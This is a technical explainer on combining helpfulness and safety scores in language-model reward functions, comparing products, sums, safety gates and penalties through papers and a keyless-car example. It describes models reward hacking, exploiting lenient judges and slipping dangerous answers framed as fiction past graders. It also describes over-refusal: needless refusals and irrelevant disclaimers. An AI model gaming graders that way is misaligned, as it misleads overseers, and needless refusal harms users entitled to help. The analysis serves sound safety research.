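Logarithms preserve order, so a product of scores ranks responses exactly as a weighted sum of the log scores would. Each score's exponent in the product is its weight in the sum and determines how much a proportional change in that score matters. If the exponents are equal, doubling helpfulness makes up for halving safety, whether safety falls from 0.9 to 0.45 or from 0.1 to 0.05.

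### How the exchange rate tightens near zero

A small loss of safety, ds, lowers ln R by b × ds/s, and a small gain in helpfulness, dh, raises it by a × dh/h. Setting the two equal gives the exchange rate:

helpfulness needed per unit of safety lost = (b/a) × (h/s)

When helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied with equal exponents and helpfulness is 0.6, offsetting a small drop in safety takes a gain in helpfulness 0.67 times as large as the drop when safety is 0.9, 6 times as large when safety is 0.1 and 60 times as large when safety is 0.01. With an equally weighted sum, the gain needed always equals the drop.

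If every score lies between 0 and 1, a product can't exceed its smallest factor. An answer with a safety score of 0.1 gets a reward of at most 0.1, however helpful it is. This ceiling disappears if helpfulness has no upper limit, because a helpfulness score of 20 would give the same answer a reward of 2.

Even with the ceiling, a dangerous answer doesn't always get the lowest reward. The table shows the reward for each of the four answers about keyless cars, using three different exponents on safety.

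| Answer | h × s | h × s² | h × s⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (step-by-step instructions) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| B (general explanation) | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| C (bare refusal) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D (refusal with useful advice) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the plain product, the general explanation (B) scores highest, but the dangerous instructions (A) score higher than the bare refusal (C). GRPO's advantages are then −0.84 for A and −1.09 for C, so training discourages the refusal more than the instructions. C overtakes A when 0.1^b is below 0.05, which means an exponent b above about 1.3. Above about 3.85, D overtakes B, and training starts to favour declining over a general explanation. Any exponent between these two values gives the order B, D, C, A.

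When safety is exactly 0, the product is 0 for any positive exponents. A fully helpful answer with no safety and a fully safe answer with no helpfulness both score 0, so training does not favor the useless answer over the dangerous one.

A developer could use ln R as the reward instead of R. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the scores would need a floor. With a floor of 0.001, a fully helpful but unsafe answer and a fully safe but useless one both get about −6.9, so they still tie. A reward that low would also shrink the differences among the good answers' advantages, as a harsh failing reward does in a safety gate.

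### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 using a product of reward signals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which replaced training that rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to comply or refuse. Under the older method, the wording of a request could matter more than what the answer would contain. For example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

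The new reward is

R = helpfulness × safety

One reward model scores how far the response complies with OpenAI's content policy. Full compliance gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline violation of low severity gets an intermediate score. Another reward model scores helpfulness from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high score by doing what the user asked, or by helping indirectly with a clear explanation of why it declines and safe alternatives.

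When a request has no safe direct answer, counting indirect helpfulness gives a refusal with useful alternatives a positive reward, while a severe violation gets zero. A refusal that the grader scores as worthless also gets zero, so it still ties with the violation.

It also changes how much risk is worth taking. Suppose an attempt to answer the question about keyless cars has probability u of producing something with a safety score of 0, and otherwise produces answer B. Its average reward is 0.54 × (1 − u). If the only alternative is the bare refusal, at 0.05, attempting an answer earns more on average even when 90 per cent of attempts are unsafe. If the alternative is D, at 0.40, it earns more only when fewer than 26 per cent are unsafe. A product whose lowest value is 0 therefore does little to deter risky attempts unless the model has a well-rewarded way to decline.

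The helpfulness grader then has to score indirect help lower than a good direct answer wherever the policy allows a direct answer. OpenAI's policy permits broad overviews of the methods car thieves use, which is roughly what B gives. If the grader raised D's helpfulness from 0.4 to 0.6 for its constructive advice, D's reward would be 0.60, higher than B's 0.54, and training would favour declining a question the model was allowed to answer.

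The formula is less strict than the aim Yuan and colleagues describe, which is to maximise helpfulness while strictly adhering to safety constraints. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.7 earns 0.70, while a fully safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6 earns 0.60. The model can therefore earn more by accepting a mild violation in exchange for more help, although a severe violation earns no reward.

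### What the safe-completion experiments found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models used a setup similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The other two models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, were released products that also differed in architecture, data and general ability.

The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, and graded the responses. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the others. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer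 on malicious prompts.

The helpfulness results need to be compared with some care. The graders scored only responses they had already judged safe, so each model's average covers a different set of responses. The scale also gives 1 point for a flat refusal and 3 for concrete safe alternatives, which closely matches what the new reward encourages.

The human evaluation is more independent, because the reviewers used their own judgement without seeing OpenAI's policy. Three to five people compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

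| Measure | Controlled, refusal training | Controlled, safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Reviewers rated a third fewer responses as clearly unsafe in the controlled pair, and half as many in the product pair.

The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts about biological risks, an automated grader rated 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking. In the controlled pair, the new model did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity, but Yuan and colleagues suggest that these extra failures were probably minor. That would fit a reward that gives partial credit for mild violations.

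These experiments support the whole training method, but they can't show how much the product contributed. Before reinforcement learning, the two models in the controlled comparison learned from different examples. One learned to comply or refuse, while the other learned to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. Their rewards also measured different things and combined them differently. A test of the product alone would keep the same examples and two graders, and replace only the multiplication with a weighted sum or a gate.

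### Products compared directly with sums

Three studies ran such a comparison on reasoning, tool use and factual accuracy, but none measured whether responses could cause harm.

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The model first decides whether a question needs step-by-step reasoning, then reasons if it does, then answers. The reward is

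R = 0.9 × (decision × reasoning × answer) + 0.1 × format

The decision and the answer each score 0 or 1. The reasoning score is the average of three pass-or-fail checks by a judging model, for logic, factual support and agreement with the final answer. The researchers compared the product of these three scores with their plain average. The last row of the table comes from a separate ablation in which they rewarded only the answer.

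| Reward | MathVision | LogicVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 49.4 | 63.8 | 66.1 |
| Average | 46.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Answer only | 47.3 | 61.4 | not reported |

The product beat the average by two to three points on all three benchmarks. The average also did slightly worse than rewarding the answer alone, so the two extra components helped only in the product. Shu and colleagues attribute this to compensation. The average still gives a lucky guess with no reasoning a third of the reward, while the product gives it none.

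The formula can still give failures some credit because the format term is outside the product. When every product in a group is 0, the format term alone determines the advantages.

In Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, the product covers an even smaller part of the reward. The study trained an agent that helps financial advisers by looking up portfolios and market data. The total reward is a sum of four terms, for format, correctness, efficiency and compliance with financial regulations, and only correctness is a product:

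correctness = valid tool names × share of required tools used × accuracy of the inputs

The first factor is 0 if the agent invents a tool and 1 otherwise. When Liu replaced this product with a sum, the tool error rate rose from 15 to 22 per cent and the task completion rate fell from 88 to 80 per cent. A reward that recorded only success or failure gave an error rate of 21 per cent and a completion rate of 82 per cent, so here too the sum did slightly worse than the simplest alternative. The evidence is limited because one researcher ran the tests on 500 private questions that nobody else can check.

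Compliance is the component closest to safety, and Liu subtracted 10 for breaking a rule instead of using a multiplier. The other three terms are each meant to be at most 1, so a perfect answer that breaks a rule scores about −7, while any compliant answer scores at least 0. The final agent broke rules in 0.8 per cent of cases, but that result also depends on a later training stage, which used pairs of responses ranked by compliance officers. The first version of that stage made the agent refuse 8 per cent of requests unnecessarily. Adding about 300 pairs in which a helpful response beat an overcautious one, and strengthening the penalty for drifting, reduced this to 1.5 per cent.

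*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an all-or-nothing reward for factual accuracy. A model writes a response based on a set of documents, and a second copy of the model splits the response into claims, each phrased as a question with an answer. A third copy answers the same questions from the documents without seeing the response. If all of its answers match the second copy's, the reward is 0, and otherwise it is −1. This reward equals the product of the claims' scores (1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch) minus 1.

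The alternative was a proportional reward equal to minus the share of claims that failed. Under that rule, a model can reduce the penalty for a false claim by adding true ones. One false claim lowers the reward by 0.2 in an answer with five claims but by only 0.05 in an answer with twenty. The all-or-nothing reward gave an average score of 61.25 over seven tests, compared with 55.46 for the proportional one. Li and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run by its scores on the test benchmarks themselves, which probably makes the absolute figures too high.

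The all-or-nothing rule also creates an incentive to avoid the task, because each extra claim makes failure more likely, as each extra condition does in a safety gate. As stated, the rule gives full reward even to an answer with no checkable claims, which avoids the task much as a needless refusal does.

*MARCH* also compared two sets of reward values. Scoring failures −1 and successes 0 gave an average of 59.06, while scoring them 0 and 1 gave 50.42. The gap between success and failure is 1 in both schemes, which counts against Li and colleagues' suggestion that the second provides too little contrast when successes are rare. A more likely cause is PPO, their training algorithm, which compares each reward with a learned prediction that may be far off at first. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward instead, so the two schemes would give identical advantages.

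### Multiplying an average by safety terms

ToolRLA puts a product inside a sum. Research on self-driving cars often does the reverse and multiplies a weighted average by safety terms. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for driving systems, simulates four seconds of a planned route and scores it as

score = collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time margin + 2 × comfort) / 12

The collision factor is 0 if the car is at fault for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. The road factor is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. Progress is the distance travelled as a share of the distance a safe planner could cover, and the time margin is 0 if the car comes too close to a collision.

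This design separates terms that designers treat as non-negotiable from terms that can make up for one another. A car with full marks for time margin and comfort and 0.8 for progress scores 0.92. If it hit a static object, it would score at most 0.46, and if it hit a pedestrian, 0. The weights inside the average mattered less, since the top three entries in a competition kept their ranks when the organisers made the weights equal.

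Under this formula, a car can't gain by driving into an obstacle instead of waiting. A stationary car with full marks for time margin and comfort scores 7/12, or 0.58, while hitting the obstacle earns at most 0.5. But 0.58 is a high score for doing nothing, and the car would also earn it on an empty road. Progress is only one term in the average, so a car that doesn't move keeps its points for the other terms. If a developer trained a policy on this score, the policy's preference for standing still would resemble over-refusal. *NAVSIM* uses the score to evaluate driving systems, not to train them.

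A later version of the score also multiplies by factors for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, and adds lane keeping and a second comfort measure to the average (*SparseDriveV2*, 2026). Having four multipliers makes it more likely that one mistaken zero will reduce the whole score to zero. *PlanWAM* (2026) describes a safeguard that compares the system with the human driver recorded in the same scene. If the human also scored 0 on a term, the evaluator sets that term to 1. This prevents an overly strict rule from failing a sensible manoeuvre, but it also removes the system's penalty when the human drove badly.

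### Turning raw scores into probabilities

A product needs scores with a meaningful zero, which reward models trained on comparisons don't provide. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) solve this by converting each score into a probability before multiplying.

For each prompt and each component, they choose a comparison response, and call a new response good if people would prefer it to that one. The standard preference formula then gives the probability that the response is good:

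pᵢ = σ(rᵢ − cᵢ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here rᵢ is the response's score and cᵢ is the comparison response's score. Any constant the reward model adds for a given prompt appears in both scores and cancels.

They then ask what reward would make the policy favour responses that are good on every component. The target is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × P(good on all)^(1/β)

The best policy under a penalty for drifting has the form π_ref × exp(R/β), so the two match when R is the logarithm of P(good on all). If the judgements on different components are independent for a given response, that probability is the product of the separate ones, and

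R = ln σ(r₁ − c₁) + … + ln σ(rₖ − cₖ)

Adding these transformed scores is therefore the same as taking the logarithm of a product of probabilities.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses. One has a 90 per cent chance of being good on each of two components, and the other has a 45 per cent chance on the first and 99 per cent on the second. The sums of their raw scores are equal, because the odds multiply to 81 in both cases, so training on raw scores wouldn't favour either. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45. With β at 1, the transformed reward raises the odds of the balanced response over the other by a factor of 1.8.

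The slope of ln σ(z) is 1 − p, so training will concentrate on components where p is low. For the lopsided response, the slopes are 0.55 and 0.01, so a small gain in raw score on the weak component raises the combined reward 55 times as much as the same gain on the strong one. For the balanced response, the two gains have equal effects. The transformation also limits the contribution of very high scores. Raising helpfulness from the comparison response's level to infinity adds only ln 2, or 0.69, so extra detail can't make up for a large loss of safety. But if both scores are far below their comparison levels, both slopes are close to 1 and the rule behaves like a sum of raw scores.

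The comparison levels replace weights. If the comparison level for safety is low, most responses quickly count as safe enough, and training then concentrates on helpfulness.

The independence assumption is questionable for dangerous requests. A reviewer who believes a set of instructions works may rate it as both helpful and harmful, while a reviewer who doubts it may rate it as neither. If half the reviewers rate a response as helpful and the other half rate it as harmless, the probability that a reviewer rates it as both helpful and harmless is 0, but multiplying the two separate probabilities gives 0.25.

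Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They tried nine weightings for the ordinary sum and reported the best. The transformed reward produced responses that beat the original model's median on both components more often than the sum did, whatever the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. The advantage was largest when the penalty was weak and the sum led to reward hacking.

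That success measure counts a response only if it improves on both components. The transformation was derived from the same goal, so the measure somewhat favours the method. The judging model was also trained on the same human preferences as the reward models. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the comparison score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and the log-sigmoid without the subtraction did worse than raw scores. The method therefore depends on choosing sensible comparison levels.

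### Flattening only the safety score

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal et al., 2025) starts from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how people value a good. An extra loaf of bread is worth a great deal to someone with none and almost nothing to someone with plenty. Similarly, improving a very low reward score should count for much more than improving a high one.

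Their transformation has a threshold τ, a slope m for scores below it and a curve for scores above it. With the curvature they chose, it is

T(r) = ln(r − τ + 1) if r > τ

T(r) = m × (r − τ) if r ≤ τ

They applied it only to harmlessness and added the result to an unchanged helpfulness score. They chose τ = 0 and m = 2 after searching a few settings. One unit of harmlessness then counts for 2 below the threshold but only 0.25 at a score of 3.

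This protects less than a product does. The Inada conditions require the slope to rise without limit as the score approaches its minimum, as the slope of ln s does near 0, but here it stays at 2. Two more units of helpfulness can therefore make up for one more unit of harm, however harmful the response already is.

The team trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the transformed rewards and used a larger model to compare the resulting answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. The table shows the share of decided comparisons that the transformed version won.

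| Version | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformation | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| No extra penalty below the threshold | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| No flattening above the threshold | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

The full version was less harmful without losing helpfulness. In examples from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, the model trained on the plain sum answers questions about food and surge protectors with irrelevant medical disclaimers. The transformation reduced this form of reward hacking.

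Flattening high scores without penalising low ones made the model evasive, and its helpfulness collapsed. The paper doesn't explain why a milder penalty for harm would have that effect. The version with only the steeper penalty did better on helpfulness than the full transformation and still beat the plain sum on harmlessness, so a simple change of slope at the threshold may provide much of the benefit. The plain sum used untuned equal weights, while the transformation's settings came from a search, so a sum with tuned weights would have been a fairer comparison.

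### Zeros, negative scores and long products

The plain product has three practical weaknesses. The first, which it shares with safety gates, is that every response in a group often gets a reward of 0. If each response has to pass three independent checks and passes each half the time, all the responses in a group of eight get 0 about 34 per cent of the time.

Training on worked examples before reinforcement learning reduces the problem. Liu began with 4,200 examples, after which 45 per cent of sampled attempts had a positive correctness score. That share rose to 78 per cent during reinforcement learning. Shu and colleagues used 400,000 examples and removed problems that the model couldn't solve.

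Developers can also add a small constant ε to helpfulness before multiplying:

R = (h + ε) × s = h × s + ε × s

Adding a small constant ε to the helpfulness score gives a safe but useless response a reward of ε, while a response with a safety score of 0 still gets 0, so the safe response now ranks higher. With ε at 0.1, the four answers about keyless cars get 0.11, 0.63, 0.15 and 0.50, and the bare refusal now beats the dangerous instructions. Adding a constant to one component can change how a product ranks responses, and here the developer uses that deliberately. The drawback is that refusing a harmless request also earns a small reward, so ε should stay well below the helpfulness of an ordinary good answer. The constant belongs only on helpfulness, because adding it to safety would give dangerous answers credit for being helpful.

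Multiplicative penalties can also improve a negative score instead of lowering it. A factor of 0.5 for a safety violation reduces a reward of 2 to 1, but it raises a reward of −2 to −1. Fractional exponents don't work with negative scores either, because a negative number raised to the power 1.3 isn't a real number. Converting scores to probabilities, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids both problems. A developer who has to keep negative rewards can subtract a penalty instead.

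Finally, products shrink as a developer adds components, which can also shrink the effect of safety. Suppose two responses differ only in safety, at 1.0 and 0.5, and score 0.8 on everything else. Their rewards differ by 0.40 with one other component, but by 0.07 with nine. Under the closed-form optimum with β at 0.1, the first gap multiplies the odds of the safer response by about 55 and the second by about 2. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can hide this, but a penalty for drifting, or any other term added outside the product, still becomes stronger relative to safety.

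Taking the tenth root of a ten-part product restores its overall size but not the effect of safety, since the gap is then about 0.05. A better remedy is to leave safety's exponent at 1 and give each of the nine other components an exponent of 1/9. The gap then returns to 0.40 and stays there as the developer adds components with the same score, as long as the exponents other than safety's still add up to 1.

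## Choosing a function and testing the choice

The table shows how each kind of function ranks the four answers about keyless cars: step-by-step instructions (A), a general explanation (B), a bare refusal (C) and a refusal with useful advice (D). The conditional rewards use the formula main × (1 + λ × secondary)/(1 + λ) with the graded scores and λ = 1.

| Function | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
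| Weighted sum, equal weights | B, D, A, C |
| Weighted sum, 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety | D, B, C, A |
| Safety gate at 0.7, failing reward −1 | B, D, C, A |
| Safety gate at 0.95, failing reward −1 | D, C, then A and B tied |
| Conditional reward, safety first | B, D, C, A |
| Conditional reward, helpfulness first | B, A, D, C |
| Strict order, safety first | D, C, B, A |
| Safety first with a slack of 0.1 | B, D, C, A |
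| Product, h × s | B, D, A, C |
| Product, h × s² | B, D, C, A |

Most developers would probably want the order B, D, C, A, and every family can produce it, even a weighted sum with weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on safety. Ranking a few sample answers can therefore help developers rule out a bad setting, but it isn't enough to choose a family. The families differ more when helpfulness scores rise, when the safety grader makes mistakes, or when good answers are rare.

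### Four questions that narrow the choice

**Could any amount of help justify a violation?** Under the Safety First axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues, no amount of help justifies even the smallest chance of a violation. Any assistant that answers questions has some chance of a violation, so a developer who accepts the axiom should prefer one that refuses everything. Developers who say that no help could justify a violation probably mean only that a response that breaks the rule should get no credit for being useful, and a safety gate does this. If a lot of help could make up for a mild violation, a product or a weighted sum is a better fit.

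The four functions behave much more alike when the safety score s is pass/fail (0 or 1) than when it is graded. Suppose s is pass/fail and the helpfulness score h is between 0 and 1. The product h × s is then a gate that gives every failing response a reward of 0. The sum h + w × s, with w above 1, ranks every passing response above every failing one, as a strict order does. But the sum and the strict order still prefer the more helpful of two failing responses, while the product gives both 0. With a graded score, the developer also has to choose a threshold for a gate, a slack for a strict order or an exponent for a product.

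**How reliable is the safety grader?** The developer needs to know what share of violations the grader misses and what share of safe answers it wrongly flags. A gate still works well when the grader misses violations, but it works badly when the grader flags safe answers.

**Are safe and useful responses common enough to learn from?** If very few sampled responses pass a gate, the policy learns nothing from many groups of responses. The developer then needs to train on worked examples first or give failing responses graded rewards.

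| Situation | Function to try first |
|---|---|
| No help could justify the violation, and the grader detects it reliably | Safety gate |
| Violations vary in severity, and help can make up for mild ones | Product, with a larger exponent on safety |
| The components are ordinary goals, and one is easy to earn without the other | Conditional reward, with the harder goal first |
| There are only a few safety grades, and any difference between them should decide | Strict order |
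| The components are minor and don't affect each other's value | Weighted sum |

### Raising the task reward

One way to test a candidate function is to hold the safety score of A, the dangerous answer, at 0.1 and raise its helpfulness score to see when it overtakes B. A overtakes B at a helpfulness score of 1.4 under an equal-weight sum, 5.4 under the product, 13.4 under the safety-first conditional reward and about 49 under h × s². It never overtakes B under the gate or the strict order.

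Balogh (2026) proves a general version of this in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. An agent assigns each action a value and picks the highest-valued action. Some actions are forbidden, and a rule changes their values before the agent chooses. Proposition 1 covers the rules developers are most likely to try.

Suppose the best permitted action has value v and a forbidden one has value t. Subtracting a fixed penalty c from the forbidden action's value gives t − c, which still exceeds v when t > v + c. Multiplying t by a positive constant g instead gives gt, which exceeds v when t > v/g. If t has no upper limit, no fixed penalty or positive multiplier can guarantee that the permitted action scores higher.

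If every value lies between −M and M, a penalty can work. The best permitted action is worth at least −M and a forbidden one at most M − c after the penalty. The permitted action always wins if

M − c < −M, which means c > 2M

With a penalty of exactly 2M, the two can tie. A developer who clips the total of the other rewards to between −5 and 5 therefore needs a penalty above 10. By the same reasoning, rewards between 0 and 1 need a penalty above 1, the width of the range.

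Excluding forbidden actions works whatever the values are, because the agent never compares forbidden actions with permitted ones. Balogh shows that exclusion is also the only rule that works for unbounded values if permitted values stay unchanged. If a forbidden action is given any finite value, every permitted action could have a value 1 lower, and the agent would then prefer the forbidden action.

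Training needs finite rewards, so a developer can't literally give a violation minus infinity. Balogh's alternative compresses the values into separate bands:

permitted: 1 + σ(t), forbidden: σ(t)

Since σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) lies between 0 and 1, every permitted action scores above 1 and every forbidden action scores below 1. A safety gate relies on the same separation if its reward for failing is lower than every reward for passing. The proof assumes an agent that always takes the best action, but a language model samples its answers and can produce a low-ranked one. In Balogh's trials, harmful behaviour sometimes persisted even after the measure of harm was correct, which is why the design also blocks forbidden actions when the agent acts.

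### When a multiplier can be outbid

Balogh's Theorem 2 looks at a multiplier in a small simulated world. The agent earns r per step for a task of its own, and 3 for bringing water to someone who asks. When a request is about to expire, serving it is worth 3 + γV, where V is the value of continuing well afterwards and γ is the discount factor, here 0.95. Ignoring the request is worth r + γV, and the rule multiplies this by g. The agent ignores the request when

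g(r + γV) > 3 + γV, or gr > 3 + (1 − g)γV

Raising r also raises V, which grows to about 15.3 times r. Substituting this and dividing by r leaves, for large r,

g > (1 − g) × 0.95 × 15.3, which means g > 0.936

A multiplier of 0.9 would therefore still deter the harmful action however much the reward per step increased, because it also reduces the value of everything that follows the action. But a one-off bonus for the harmful action doesn't raise V, so a large enough bonus always makes the harmful action the better choice. When r is 1, the bonus has to exceed 36 for a multiplier of 0.5 and 3,391 for a multiplier of 0.01.

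Most language-model training grades a response once, which is closer to the one-off case, so a multiplier on an unbounded helpfulness score offers only limited protection. The paper is a single-author preprint about a toy world, and its figure of 0.936 applies only there, but its argument about one-off rewards is general.

### How large a penalty has to be over many steps

For agents that act in several steps, the penalty also has to allow for harm that arrives late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps, and that the agent then receives −c at every later step. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. The unsafe route earns at most r_max for H steps before the penalty starts, while a safe route always earns at least r_min. After multiplying both totals by 1 − γ, the safe route wins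 if

(1 − γ^H) × r_max − γ^H × c < r_min

c > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the per-step penalty c has to exceed 0.11 if the harm arrives within 10 steps and 1.73 if it can take 100. In the 100-step case, a single penalty applied on arrival in the unsafe state would have to be about 173.

Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, use a hierarchy of penalties for agents that must reach a goal while avoiding certain regions. Each level is K times as large as the one below, where K is at least the length of the longest detour the agent might need. With K at 20 and a cost of 0.1 per step, the penalties are:

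| Behaviour | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Taking an ordinary step | −0.1 |
| Passing through an undesired region | −2 |
| Passing through a region to avoid, or stopping at a wrong goal | −40 |
| Stopping at one of the worst places | −800 |

A detour of 20 ordinary steps carries a total penalty of 2, no more than a single step through an undesired region. So the agent never gains by taking the route through that region if it reaches the goal either way. This is another way to encode a priority order in one number.

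The proofs assume that each action has a certain result and that training has already found the best policy. With uncertain results, a one-in-twenty chance of a penalty of 40 lowers the expected reward as much as a certain penalty of 2, so the agent can trade one priority level against another. Leahy and colleagues also found that the penalties made it harder for policies to converge, and added them only after the agent could reach its goals. When the right penalty size is unknown, *ROSARL* (2023) estimates it during learning.

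### Corrupting the safety grader

Another test introduces errors into the safety scores. Suppose the grader scores A's safety as 1.0 with probability e and as 0.1 otherwise. The average rewards are then

sum: 1.1 + 0.9e

product: 0.1 + 0.9e

gate at 0.7: e − (1 − e) = 2e − 1

B scores 1.5, 0.54 and 0.6 under these rules, so A overtakes it when e exceeds 0.44, 0.49 and 0.80.

The developer should also test the effect of false alarms. Suppose the grader scores B's safety as 0.5 instead of 0.9 with probability f. B fails the gate whenever this happens, so its average reward under the gate is 0.6 − 1.6f, which falls below D's 0.4 once f exceeds 0.125. The table gives the thresholds for five functions. The last function awards 4 points to the best answer in the group and 1 to the worst.

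| Function | A passes B | A passes C | D passes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | e > 0.44 | already ahead | f > 0.25 |
| Product, h × s | e > 0.49 | already ahead | f > 0.58 |
| Gate at 0.7, failing reward −1 | e > 0.80 | e > 0.53 | f > 0.13 |
| Conditional reward, safety first | e > 0.69 | e > 0.47 | f > 0.06 |
| Safety first with a slack of 0.1 | e > 0.75 | e > 0.25 | f > 0.33 |

The gate tolerates the highest rate of missed violations, but even a moderate false-alarm rate makes it reward declining more than a useful explanation. Changing its failing reward from −1 to 0 raises the false-alarm limit to 0.33 and lowers the missed-violation limit to 0.60. These limits are based on average rewards, and GRPO's within-group normalisation can shift them somewhat.

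A larger exponent doesn't protect a product against missed violations. With h × s⁴, a misread A still scores 1.0, but B drops to 0.39, and the best other answer is D at 0.40. A comes first once e exceeds about 0.40, a lower threshold than with the plain product.

### How often safety graders are wrong

Several studies have compared automated safety judges with people. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) did so for agents that remember past tasks, *SARSteer* (2025) for models that take spoken input, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) for a test of how a request's language and tense affect safety. The last column is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

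| Study | Violations missed | Safe answers flagged | 1 minus both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 2 of 177 (1%) | 112 of 678 (17%) | 0.82 |
| *SARSteer* | 3 of 186 (2%) | 43 of 314 (14%) | 0.85 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 26 of about 195 (13%) | about 10 of 75 (13%) | 0.73 |

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a miss rate of 9.6 per cent, but this is the 26 misses as a share of all 270 responses. The table's counts of violations and safe answers are derived from the paper's other figures.

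The rates of missed violations are well below the limits in the previous table, but all three false-alarm rates exceed the gate's limit of 0.125. If the false alarms occurred on answers like B but not on answers like D, the gate would train a model to decline questions it could have answered.

Judges differ in which kind of error they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judges on human-rights violations, three of the four judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. For one, the ratio of misses to false alarms was between five and twenty to one, depending on the prompt. The fourth raised false alarms more often than it missed violations.

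*Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains why the last column matters for training. With a pass/fail grader, a good response passes with probability 1 minus the false-alarm rate, and a bad one passes at the miss rate. The difference is 1 minus both rates, and the average training signal shrinks by that factor. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that training still improves the policy, only more slowly, as long as the difference is positive, and makes the policy worse if it is negative. (Papers on correctness graders call a wrongly accepted response a false positive. Papers on safety judges, such as *Know Thy Judge* (2025), call an unsafe response wrongly judged safe a false negative.)

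The difference can be positive on average but negative for a particular kind of response. Suppose the grader passes 85 per cent of safe answers to some question but 95 per cent of dangerous answers phrased as fiction. The difference for these responses is −0.10, so training will favour the dangerous fiction. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a similar local fault in programming, where weak tests sometimes reward faulty code. The average effect on held-out performance stayed within the limit set in advance, but close to half of the reward given in error went to code with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that could be identified beforehand.

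If the grader always scores A's safety as 1.0, A scores at least as high as every other answer on both components. Any function that rewards both helpfulness and safety then ranks A first, so changing the weights, threshold or exponent can't correct the ranking.

Bad labels can create such an error. Balogh's Theorem 3 considers a grader that learns from a mixture of correct labels ℓ and misleading labels λ. If the misleading labels have a share f of the weight, its score settles at (1 − f)ℓ + fλ. A harmful action passes a threshold of τ when

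f ≥ (τ − ℓ)/(λ − ℓ)

Balogh uses a threshold of 0.5. If answer A has a true score of 0.1 and misleading labels give it 1, its average score reaches that threshold when 44 per cent of the labels are misleading. At a threshold of 0.7, the limit rises to 67 per cent.

### Which grader error a policy finds

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether developers can predict which fault a policy will exploit. They trained a small model on mathematics with language models as judges and tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept. For each kind, they calculated its exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step. They did this by multiplying how often the starting policy wrote that kind of answer, how often the judge accepted it, and the number of responses per step.

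Policies exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs. The first kind of exploit to appear was the one with the highest exposure in all 12, but the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. No kind with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 training steps. The unmodified model produced answers of these kinds only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its fine-tuning data. Runs without this addition showed no exploitation, though longer runs might.

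In the study, exploits took hold only on hard problems. A rewarded response in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one rewarded, but 0.54 if six are rewarded. If safe and useful answers are rare, training may therefore very strongly reinforce a dangerous answer that the grader mistakenly rewards. The study didn't cover safety, but a developer can do the same calculation for each kind of dangerous answer before training.

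Adding more judges may not remove the errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on the outputs of attacked models and found accuracy close to chance. The sample contained only outputs that another judge had flagged, which left out most of the easy cases. But the judges often made the same errors, so a majority vote wouldn't have helped much.

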